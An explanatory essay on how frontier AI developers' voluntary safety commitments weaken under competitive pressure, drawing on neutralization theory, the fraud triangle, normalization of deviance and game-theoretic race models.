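# How safety commitments erode inside AI developers under competitive pressure

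## What AI companies promised about safety, and how a promise can erode

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have published promises about how they will test those models, which protections they will add, and when they would hold a model back. Some promises came out of talks with governments, and the companies wrote the rest themselves. Several companies have since weakened, postponed or reinterpreted their promises, sometimes without a public explanation.

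These companies are usually called frontier AI developers. In 2024, sixteen companies accepted a definition of "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). The standard therefore rises as models improve, and a company that stops advancing no longer meets it. The developers that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its laboratory Google DeepMind) and xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

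Staying at the frontier is expensive. Training a new model takes huge amounts of specialised computing hardware, which a company has to buy or rent long before the model earns anything. The money comes from investors, a rich parent company or sales of earlier models, and a company that looks like a leader can raise it more easily from all three. Release dates matter too, because customers can switch to whichever model is best this month. Much of the safety testing happens once the model is finished, when each extra week of tests delays sales. Safety researchers also need computing power that could otherwise go into the next model.

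*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance arrangements, describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut and concludes that competition pushes commitments to erode over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes this pressure, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

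### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the commitments directly concern the release of a model. The companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team models, which means attacking them to find out what harm they can do. They also promised to publish a report on every significant new model, with the safety tests they had run and the limitations they had found. The other commitments cover matters such as cybersecurity, labels for AI-generated images and sound, and research on social risks.

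The wording of the commitments gives companies considerable discretion. In the July text, preserved in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company releasing the second-best model could argue that it owed no report. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they apply to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version sets a deadline for the report or any condition under which a company would have to stop.

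The stopping condition came the next year, on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also promised to publish a safety framework, with rules for doing this, before a summit in France in early 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said a voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

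Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Six of the original sixteen signatories are missing from its list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of them may have published something that METR did not count.

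### What a safety framework contains

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a year.

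Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds and safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need specified protections, for example the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A safeguard is one of those protections, and it may be part of the model, the service around it, or the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements.

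| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the framework | 12 |

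In METR's comparison, all twelve companies provided for changing their frameworks, but only eight described conditions for halting development. Even eight is a generous count, because it includes Nvidia, which wrote only of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft, by contrast, wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The comparison also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

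### From threshold to release

Suppose a company has trained a model that knows a lot of biology and wants to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the next steps in detail, and other frameworks have roughly the same steps.

The company has already set its thresholds. At OpenAI, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

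Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. A score above a preset mark suggests, but does not prove, that the model has crossed the threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can accept that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials with human participants. The group considers all the evidence, which is often unclear. In August, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model.

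If the model is over the threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards work. These might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users and blocking suspicious ones, or giving only vetted customers access to the riskiest abilities. A Safeguards Report describes how the harm could still happen, the evidence for each safeguard, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

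The recommendation is advice to OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, who makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks (Google and some others call theirs a model card). Outsiders usually have little other evidence of whether the company followed its own procedure.

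The same few people hold most of the power to apply and amend a company's safety framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without its participation, and amendments to the framework follow the same process as release decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions on models and interprets the policy. Some outside checks exist, such as the roughly annual third-party review of procedure that Anthropic promises to commission, but nobody outside these companies has to agree before the text changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, likewise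 finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Four kinds of erosion

Erosion here means the weakening, delaying, reinterpreting or ignoring of a commitment after a company has made it. It takes four forms:

- Changing the rule: the company rewrites the text so that it demands less. xAI's framework of February 2025 used "would" for its commitments and the August version used "may", as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found.
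- Rereading the rule: the text stays the same, but the company settles on an interpretation under which it does not apply. Anthropic once replaced tests that its policy named without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment.
- Delaying: the company does what it promised, but late. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month interval had run out.
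- Ignoring: the promise stands and the company does not carry it out. Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and the danger level, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish any such margin.

The last three examples come from Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy. The review is still on the policy's update page (Anthropic (2026)). The examples are small, and Anthropic judged that they posed minimal risk. The evidence is also biased, since a company that never checks itself produces no such list.

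One kind of erosion can turn into another. After running tests late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between them from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over better ones, which is plausible. Still, Anthropic extended the deadline after missing it, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or has changed the rule to fit its habits.

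### When a revision is justified

Nobody knows yet how best to measure these risks, so safety frameworks should change as companies learn more. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, on condition that they publish the changes and the reasons. Some revisions strengthen a framework rather than erode it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

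Revisions that demand less are harder to judge, and a good deal depends on the kind of reason the company gives. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the weapons risk in question came from many users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. An outside expert can examine that argument. The February 2026 rewrite rested instead on the argument that a company acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low if its rivals carry on. That may well be true, but any company in the race could say the same about almost any safeguard, so it needs closer checking than an argument about how an attack would work.

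Disclosure and timing matter as well. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks, records that the same rewrite removed a promise to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. Anthropic's announcement explained that the company was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one. A company also has less to gain from relaxing a threshold years before any model gets near it than from relaxing one that is holding up a finished model. A weaker rule is easiest to defend when the company openly gave a reason that concerns the risk itself, and did so before the old rule stood in the way of a launch. Most real revisions meet some of these conditions but not others.

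### Why most of this is lawful

A legal commentary on JD Supra describes the White House commitments as imposing "non-binding duties". The Seoul text the companies signed was also voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) calls its own policy a "voluntary framework". Making such a promise does not by itself make it enforceable in court.

A few laws, including California's SB 53, now require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI responded by writing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy, including for practices that, by OpenAI's account (2026), go beyond current legal requirements. It contains the promise to halt development at the Critical level, which has no equally explicit counterpart in the legal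 document. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its policy. A company could therefore break one of its more ambitious promises without obviously breaking the law.

When an AI company breaks a safety rule, the rule is usually its own, and the person who approved the breach may also have had the authority to change the rule. Employees can still take such a rule seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic both invite staff to report suspected violations of their safety frameworks, and promise to investigate and take corrective action when a report proves true.

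## How insiders justify breaking rules: the criminological accounts and their evidence

People often break rules they believe in. Criminologists began to study this closely in the mid-twentieth century, mainly among teenage delinquents and embezzlers, and later researchers extended the work to managers, soldiers, smokers and office workers. These accounts concern any rule that a person accepts and then breaks, so they could apply to AI safety commitments even though most of those commitments are not law.

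### Sykes and Matza's five techniques

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) doubted the explanation many sociologists of the 1950s gave for juvenile delinquency, which was a subculture whose values were the reverse of respectable society's. Many delinquents felt guilt or shame when the police caught them. They often admired honest people, and they thought it acceptable to rob some people but not others. Someone who thought theft was right would have little reason to do any of this.

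Sykes and Matza pointed out that most rules have exceptions. Killing is wrong, but soldiers may kill enemies in battle, and the criminal law excuses people who acted in self-defence or from necessity. Delinquents, they argued, stretch such exceptions further than the law or society would allow. A delinquent goes on believing in the rule and decides that it does not cover this case. Sykes and Matza called these justifications techniques of neutralization, because they neutralize the disapproval, from others and from the person's own conscience, that would normally hold the person back. They described five:

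- Denial of responsibility: the person blames forces outside his or her control. A delinquent might point to bad companions or a slum neighbourhood, and an employee might say that the boss insisted.
- Denial of injury: the person feels that nobody really got hurt. A car thief "borrowed" the car. An embezzler who means to put the money back can think in the same way.
- Denial of the victim: the injured party deserved it, or is too distant or abstract to seem real. Some employees who feel badly treated see fraud as revenge on their employer, as Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, notes.
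- Condemnation of the condemners: the person attacks the motives of those who object. Delinquents call the police corrupt, and an employee facing an inquiry might call the investigators hypocrites.
- Appeal to higher loyalties: the person puts a smaller group's claims first. A delinquent refuses to inform on a friend, and a sales manager pays a bribe to keep a good customer for the firm.

Sykes and Matza studied what a justification does for the person who uses it, not whether it is true. A thief who blames a bad neighbourhood may be partly right. An accurate excuse can still work as a neutralization, so a person who offers one is not necessarily lying.

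Sykes and Matza argued that rationalizations also come before the act and make it possible, whereas most people think of them as something an offender invents afterwards to escape blame. They qualified this claim. They called the existing research "scattered and fragmentary", accepted that delinquents often felt guilty despite their justifications, and thought that some were so cut off from conventional society that they needed none.

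### Later techniques and a fuller classification

Other researchers added to the list. In 1974 Carl Klockars described the metaphor of the ledger, in which a person decides that their good deeds outweigh the bad ones. An employee might use it to justify taking office supplies after years of hard work for the company. In 1981 William Minor added the defence of necessity, in which people claim that any other choice was worse or impossible. Unlike people who use the ordinary denial of responsibility, they admit that they made a choice.

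By the 2010s the lists of neutralization techniques overlapped badly. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) tried to sort them out. They collected 1,251 different examples from the academic and professional literature and arranged them in four groups of three techniques, with five variants of each technique.

| Group | What the person argues | Techniques | Workplace example |
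|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | It did not happen, or not like that | Nuancing, denying or inventing facts | Tobacco managers dismiss critics' evidence of harm as opinion |
| Negating the norm | The rule does not decide this case | Reducing the norm to facts, appealing to another norm, relativizing the violation | A company calls a bribe "hospitality" |
| Blaming the circumstances | I could not do otherwise | Blaming limited options, a limited role or limited choice | A manager says "We have to hit the numbers" |
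| Hiding behind oneself | I did not know, or could not help it | Claiming imperfect knowledge, capabilities or intentions | A marketer pleads desperation |

The order of the groups matters because a person who disputes the facts has admitted nothing and can still fall back on the other three, while a person who blames circumstances has already conceded that something wrong happened. Kaptein and van Helvoort infer that offenders will prefer the earlier groups where they can, but leave this for others to test.

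Several of the variants concern other people's conduct. One is that somebody else would do the same thing, only worse. Another, which some researchers call the pioneer's lament, is that one person's restraint achieves nothing unless everyone joins in. Both resemble Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its promise to pause alone. The resemblance does not settle whether that reason was sound, because a neutralization can be true.

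To check their classification, Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to sort 30 of the examples. They chose the same technique as Kaptein and van Helvoort in 93% of cases and the same variant in 85%. So people can use the labels fairly consistently, but the exercise did not test whether the justifications cause anyone to break a rule.

The classification is also much broader than the original idea. It includes flat denial, for example. Kaptein and van Helvoort cite a 2012 study by Stadler and Benson in which 21% of a sample of white-collar prisoners denied any involvement in the offence. Sykes and Matza's theory explains how people who accept a rule claim an exception to it, so it does not apply to these prisoners, who may be lying or, occasionally, innocent.

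### Cressey's embezzlers

Sykes and Matza drew on the work of Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who had interviewed people in prison for abusing positions of financial trust. Over two years he talked at length with about 125 prisoners at three prisons in Illinois, California and Indiana. All had taken their positions in good faith, and most were embezzlers. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952), Cressey used the interviews to test the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's idea that people learn crime from contact with criminal ways of behaving.

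The idea did not hold for the methods of embezzlement, because the prisoners had used the ordinary skills of their jobs. One accountant explained that students learn the techniques in accounting courses that teach them to detect embezzlement. All but one of the prisoners said that anybody in their position could have done the same.

Cressey concluded that the prisoners needed a way of describing their actions that let them see themselves as trustworthy while they used other people's money. He called this a verbalization. The most common example is "borrowing". Some prisoners had "borrowed" for long periods without ever exceeding what they thought they could repay, and did not regard themselves as criminals. Independent businessmen who had spent customers' deposits considered it close to normal business practice.

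Cressey also asked the prisoners, in at least four ways, where they had picked up these ideas. In at least 80% of cases, neither he nor the prisoner could name a source. Most had absorbed them from general attitudes, such as the belief that cheating a large, impersonal corporation is not quite a crime. In some trades, however, Cressey found that newcomers met the dubious practices as soon as they started work, and that those who would not accept them lost out to competitors who did.

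Cressey set out the full theory in his 1953 book, *Other People's Money*. It holds that people in positions of trust become embezzlers when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share with anyone, such as a gambling debt or a failing business, see that they could solve it in secret by abusing their position, and find a verbalization that fits. According to *Share Trading, Fraud and the Crash of 1929*, this secrecy also cut the embezzlers off from dispassionate advice.

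### How auditors made the fraud triangle

The fraud triangle, adapted from Cressey's three conditions, is a model in which fraud occurs only when pressure, opportunity and rationalization are all present. Most accounts credit Cressey with it, but *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle* (Tickner and Button, 2021) argues that many academics have misunderstood his part in its development, and traces some of his thinking to an earlier researcher, Riemer. The accounting scholar W. Steve Albrecht did much to popularize the model, and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which trains investigators, taught it to its members.

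After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants built the triangle into its 2002 auditing standard on fraud, SAS 99. International accounting bodies followed in 2006. An auditor can use the triangle to check whether managers are under pressure to report good results, whether internal controls are weak, and whether people in the company seem ready to excuse misconduct.

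Later writers broadened the first condition, which Cressey had defined as a problem that the person hid from everyone. In the later literature, as Lokanan describes it, pressure includes gambling and drugs, envy of richer neighbours, resentment at work, bonuses, Wall Street's expectations and a company's inability to compete with others in its industry. The wider definition makes the triangle far more useful for studying companies, since everyone in a firm may know that it is losing to a rival. It also means that evidence for Cressey's original theory is not automatically evidence for the triangle.

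### How rule-breaking becomes routine

Cressey's embezzlers acted alone and hid what they did. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand describe three mutually reinforcing processes to explain how whole departments come to take part in corruption. In institutionalization, an early corrupt decision brings some benefit, so people repeat it until it becomes routine. In rationalization, they develop shared justifications for it. In socialization, newcomers learn both the practice and the justifications from colleagues, often starting with something small. They may take part without ever having faced a clear choice to do wrong.

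Ashforth and Anand observed that euphemisms and jargon make it easier to avoid seeing a practice as wrong. Pressure from above can also help insiders justify breaking rules. In a later article with Mahendra Joshi, which Kaptein and van Helvoort cite, they quote a marketing officer on what happened at a company with growth targets: "if you missed the targets enough, you were out on your ear".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a subtler process in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, in which engineers came to expect damage that had first alarmed them. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket joint failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damage to the seals after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they studied the damage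 and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and came back. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, but their managers overruled them and NASA went ahead.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, but that what counted as acceptable under those procedures shifted one step at a time, whereas many people had assumed that the managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Schedule pressure still mattered, because it shaped what seemed reasonable to everyone involved.

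Vaughan's account of NASA competes with neutralization theory. A person who neutralizes a rule knows that it exists and feels some need to explain breaking it. By Vaughan's account, the people at NASA had little guilt to neutralize because they did not think they were breaking a rule. Ashforth and Anand's account covers both possibilities, since the people who start a practice may need excuses that those who join later do not. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases a standard slips and the people responsible say that the risk was acceptable.

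### Studies of whether justifications matter

Neutralization theory has been highly influential. Ljubicic (2018), in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt*, reports that other works had cited Sykes and Matza's article more than 700 times by the start of this century, a count from a 2005 review by Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes. But Maruna and Copes found inconsistent evidence for the theory, and suggested that overlapping definitions might be part of the reason. They also thought the theory might better explain why people keep offending than why they start.

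Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance applied the theory to workplaces in 2010. They gave employees in Finland short scenarios in which somebody breaks a computer security policy, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Employees who accepted justifications such as necessity or lack of harm were more willing to break the policy. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes, the threat of formal punishment made no significant difference. This is useful evidence for ordinary workplaces, where people mostly accept the rules. But it relies on what employees said they would do, and they reported their justifications and intentions in the same questionnaire.

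Experiments can test whether having an excuse leads people to break rules. In laboratory studies by William von Hippel and colleagues, which Kaptein and van Helvoort describe, people were more likely to cheat when they could pass it off as unintentional. Because the researchers controlled whether an excuse was available, the excuse probably caused some of the cheating. However, a laboratory task is very different from a decision that a management team discusses for months.

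Most of the evidence on managers themselves comes from interviews and documents. In the early 1980s Marshall Clinard interviewed retired middle managers from large American corporations about why companies break the law and act unethically. Many blamed pressure from top management. That answer could be a denial of responsibility, an accurate description of how the company worked, or both, and researchers can rarely tell which from an interview after the event.

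Cressey's findings have held up only in part. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated his study with 25 men in federal prison for crimes they had committed through their jobs. They found strong support for the importance of verbalizations, but about half of the men mentioned no non-shareable problem. The sample is small and limited to prisoners, but the result suggests that the justification is the more reliable part of Cressey's theory. It is also the part most likely to apply to companies, where many people share the pressure.

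The fraud triangle appears to have much stronger support. Homer (2020), in *Testing the fraud triangle*, reviewed 33 studies that had applied all three elements to financial crime. Of these, 27 supported all three elements and 32 supported at least one. Support for only one element is weak evidence for the theory, which requires all three to be present. The 27 studies are stronger evidence, but Homer included only papers that used the term "fraud triangle", and researchers who use the term may be those who already find the model useful.

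### Objection: the excuses may come afterwards

If people invent their excuses only after breaking a rule, the excuses explain how offenders live with what they did but not why they did it. Maruna and Copes regarded this as the theory's most serious problem. Cressey's evidence on this point is weak because he interviewed prisoners who had had months or years to think about their crimes. Kaptein and van Helvoort avoid the problem by treating justifications from before and after the act alike.

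Some studies do test excuses that came before the rule-breaking, as the cheating experiments did by offering participants an excuse first. Robert Agnew's 1994 analysis of a national survey that followed the same young Americans over several years found that accepting justifications for violence predicted later violence, especially among those who generally disapproved of it. This is close to what Sykes and Matza would expect, although violence among teenagers may not be a good guide to decisions in an office.

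The distinction also matters less when people break a rule repeatedly, because an excuse invented after the first breach is available before the second. This fits Maruna and Copes's suggestion about persistence, and it would fit a company that misses one deadline, explains why the deadline did not matter much, and then misses another. The first breach would still need a different explanation. To show that a justification helped cause a decision, an investigator would need a record of it from before the decision, such as an internal message or a draft.

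### Objection: the triangle may fit any case

Almost every employee has some pressure, opportunity and excuse. Once investigators know a fraud took place, they can nearly always find all three, and they may never look at the people in the same position who stayed honest. Cressey's method had a related weakness. He revised his hypothesis whenever a prisoner did not fit it, until it covered all his cases, so those cases could not independently test it.

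Cressey partly met this objection by asking the prisoners why they had not abused their positions earlier, which compares each person with his own past. The theory can also fail a test when researchers define its terms narrowly. Klenowski and Copes were able to find against the non-shareable problem because it has a definite meaning, which is that the person felt unable to tell anybody about it. Had they looked for "pressure" in the modern sense, they might well have found it in every case.

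The objection is therefore strongest against the loose version of the triangle that auditors use. The triangle doesn't have to be falsifiable if it is only a checklist of things to look into, but it does if it is meant to explain why people break rules. To test it as an explanation, researchers have to define each element before looking at a case and include cases in which people faced similar pressure and kept the rule.

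### Objection: companies are not individuals

Lokanan argues that the fraud triangle, especially as the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners teaches it, attributes fraud to an individual's weak morals and neglects the social and economic conditions around that person. Glebovskiy (2021), in *The Fraud Triangle and Model of Criminogenesis*, also criticizes its focus on individual perpetrators. Unlike an embezzler, who steals from an employer for personal reasons, a manager who breaks a rule to help the company may gain little personally and have the support of colleagues. So many people may be involved in the decision that none of them feels it was theirs.

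The criticism applies better to the fraud triangle than to the research behind it. Cressey thought that embezzlers took their justifications from the surrounding culture, including the idea that "business is business", and Sykes and Matza treated excuses as something people learn from others. Appeals to higher loyalties may be easier inside a company, because the person really is acting for a group. But extending the theory to organizations still requires evidence of who held the justification, how it spread, and whether it influenced the people who made the decision.

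*The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) tries to extend the fraud triangle to AI but leaves most of this open. It treats pressure, opportunity and rationalization as features of organizations. A company under pressure, for example, might describe a deceptive system as innovation or a technical compromise. The paper adds a fourth condition, technical opacity, meaning that even people with access to an AI system may be unable to tell what it is doing or whether somebody has manipulated it.

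To assess the model, they interviewed four auditing professionals with experience at two of the Big Four firms. All four agreed that complex systems make fraud harder to find, but they disagreed about whether opacity should be a separate element of the model. One argued that an unclear system gives people room to act unnoticed, which is what opportunity already means. Another thought that fraud could happen in such systems because nobody could see into them, even if no one had spotted a gap to exploit.

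Zweers and colleagues acknowledge that four interviews are only a starting point and that nobody has yet tried the model in a real audit. They did not compare companies that committed fraud with companies that did not, or check whether justifications came before decisions. They mostly study deception carried out with or through AI systems, such as corrupted training data and rigged loan decisions. They discuss "ethics washing", in which a company makes superficial ethical commitments to deflect scrutiny, but did not study developers that sincerely make a safety commitment and later weaken it.

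## How to test these accounts on AI companies

Before looking at the cases, an investigator should write down what each explanation predicts and which findings would count against it. The investigator should also test the criminological accounts against rival explanations, because a correct prediction is poor evidence for an account if its rivals predicted the same thing.

### What neutralization theory predicts

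According to neutralization theory, insiders who break a safety commitment still accept it in general and have a justification before they act. Evidence from inside a company could contradict either claim.

Sykes and Matza took guilt and respect for honest people as signs that delinquents accepted ordinary rules. Managers at an AI company who cut a test short might show similar signs by concealing it, speaking well of colleagues who insisted on the full procedure, or wanting an exemption for one model while the rule stayed in force for the rest. Their theory would not fit managers who said in private that they had never believed in the rule.

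The neutralization account is also harder to apply when a company rewrites a rule in public. Leaders who have honestly concluded that a rule is bad no longer accept it, so they have nothing to neutralize. They might still be neutralizing a broader norm, such as keeping promises, but an investigator has to name that norm in advance. Otherwise, the investigator can always find some norm that the company accepts and has broken.

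*Exploring the Temporal Dynamics of the Neutralization/Delinquency Relationship* (Morris and Copes, 2012) offers some evidence on timing, from teenagers in one cohort of the Denver Youth Survey. Accepting justifications predicted delinquency more robustly than the reverse, although many of the effects differed between types of offence. In a company, an early message in which somebody with influence argues that the rule does not cover this case would pass a smoking-gun test, a term from research that traces causes within a single case. Passing the test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation without ruling it out, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods. AI companies rarely publish internal messages, so the lack of one usually means little.

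If a standard instead drifted unnoticed through the normalization of deviance, the documents should contain few justifications for the change, and staff should cite earlier releases that went well as evidence that the current practice is safe.

### What the fraud triangle predicts

In its strict form, the fraud triangle predicts that safety commitments will erode when pressure, opportunity and rationalization are all present, and will not erode when any one is missing. Cressey made such a strict claim when he wrote that trust violation occurs "only when" the person justifies his own conduct to himself in words. His method sought a "universal relationship" (quoted in the reference entry *analytic induction*), which a single clear exception would refute.

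Auditors use a softer version. *AS 2401*, the PCAOB's fraud standard for auditors of American listed companies, states that the three conditions "generally are present" when fraud occurs, so a fraud that lacked one of them would not refute it. It also states that people under greater pressure find it easier to rationalize fraud. If that is right, the conditions are not independent. Pressure might produce both the breach and the excuse, in which case the excuse would be a by-product of the pressure rather than a cause of the breach.

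Testing the strict version on AI companies requires narrow definitions. Pressure should mean a dated event that made the commitment a disadvantage at that moment, such as a rival's launch. Opportunity should mean that the people who wanted the change could make it without the consent of anyone likely to object. If opportunity meant only that the company wrote its own rule, nearly every AI company would have it all the time. Rationalization should mean a justification that someone with influence held before the decision.

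A case of erosion with one element missing could then refute the triangle, and so could a commitment that survived although all three were present. The second kind of case is hard to identify because people who keep a promise seldom leave a record of the excuses they considered. An investigator who concludes that there was no rationalization just because the company kept its commitment makes the theory true by definition.

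### A race in which nobody needs an excuse

The simplest rival explanation is that a company gains by relaxing a safeguard, whatever anyone thinks of the rule. Suppose companies A and B are about to release competing models, and each can keep or relax a safeguard, such as six weeks of testing. The market is worth 10. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one relaxes, it launches first and gets 8, leaving 2 for the other. Relaxing also raises the risk of an accident, which would hurt both companies through lost trust and hasty regulation. Each company that relaxes therefore adds 2 to each company's expected losses.

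| | B keeps | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A relaxes | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Relaxing the safeguard gets A 6 instead of 5 if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B relaxes it. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and get 1 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had kept the safeguard. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

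Relaxing the safeguard gives a payoff 1 higher regardless of what the managers tell themselves. This holds even if they believe in the safeguard, feel bad about dropping it and make no excuse.

Excuses can change the decision if the payoffs include managers' discomfort at breaking the promise. Suppose that discomfort feels as bad to them as losing 2. Relaxing is then worth 4 instead of 6 against a rival that keeps the safeguard, and −1 instead of 1 against a rival that relaxes, so both companies keep it. If an excuse removes more than half of the discomfort, they relax again. Managers can also convince themselves that the danger is smaller than it is. If a company's expected accident losses from relaxing are 4, it should keep the safeguard, but it will relax if its managers persuade themselves that the losses are 2. The race and neutralization can therefore both influence one decision, and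 an excuse makes the most difference when the commercial gain is small.

The result also assumes that the companies play only once. Suppose instead that they release models year after year, can see each other's safeguards, and would each relax permanently once the other did. A company that relaxes first then gains 1 now and loses 4 in every later round. With these numbers, both can keep the safeguard as long as each values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. That requires little patience, but outsiders often cannot see how thoroughly a company tests, and a company that expects the next lead to be decisive may care little about later rounds.

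If a race explains why safety commitments erode, we should see companies weaken theirs after rivals catch up or pull ahead, and companies with a comfortable lead keep theirs. We should also see companies welcome a rule that binds everybody, since it would leave them better off than racing. Lobbying against such a rule would count against the race explanation, though a company may dislike a particular bill for other reasons.

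### The racing model and a prediction from 2024

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

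Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team no longer benefits from cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if this value is 1 or more.

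With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is halved, neither gains from cutting safety and the risk falls to zero. If the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, and it is the same if they also know each other's.

The teams in this model maximize expected utility. They have made no promises, so they have nothing to rationalize. They might reach the equilibrium through small cuts to safety as each responds to the others, which Armstrong and colleagues call a "ratchet effect". Gradual erosion alone therefore cannot distinguish a race from the normalization of deviance. The model is a thought experiment without data from real companies, and it assumes that the first AI built decides the whole outcome. It also doesn't explain why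 companies make safety promises or why they try to justify dropping them.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* that investors and suppliers of computing power have great leverage over AI developers and need to justify enormous spending. They concluded that responsible scaling policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months later, and Gallagher cites the forecast as one that came true in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

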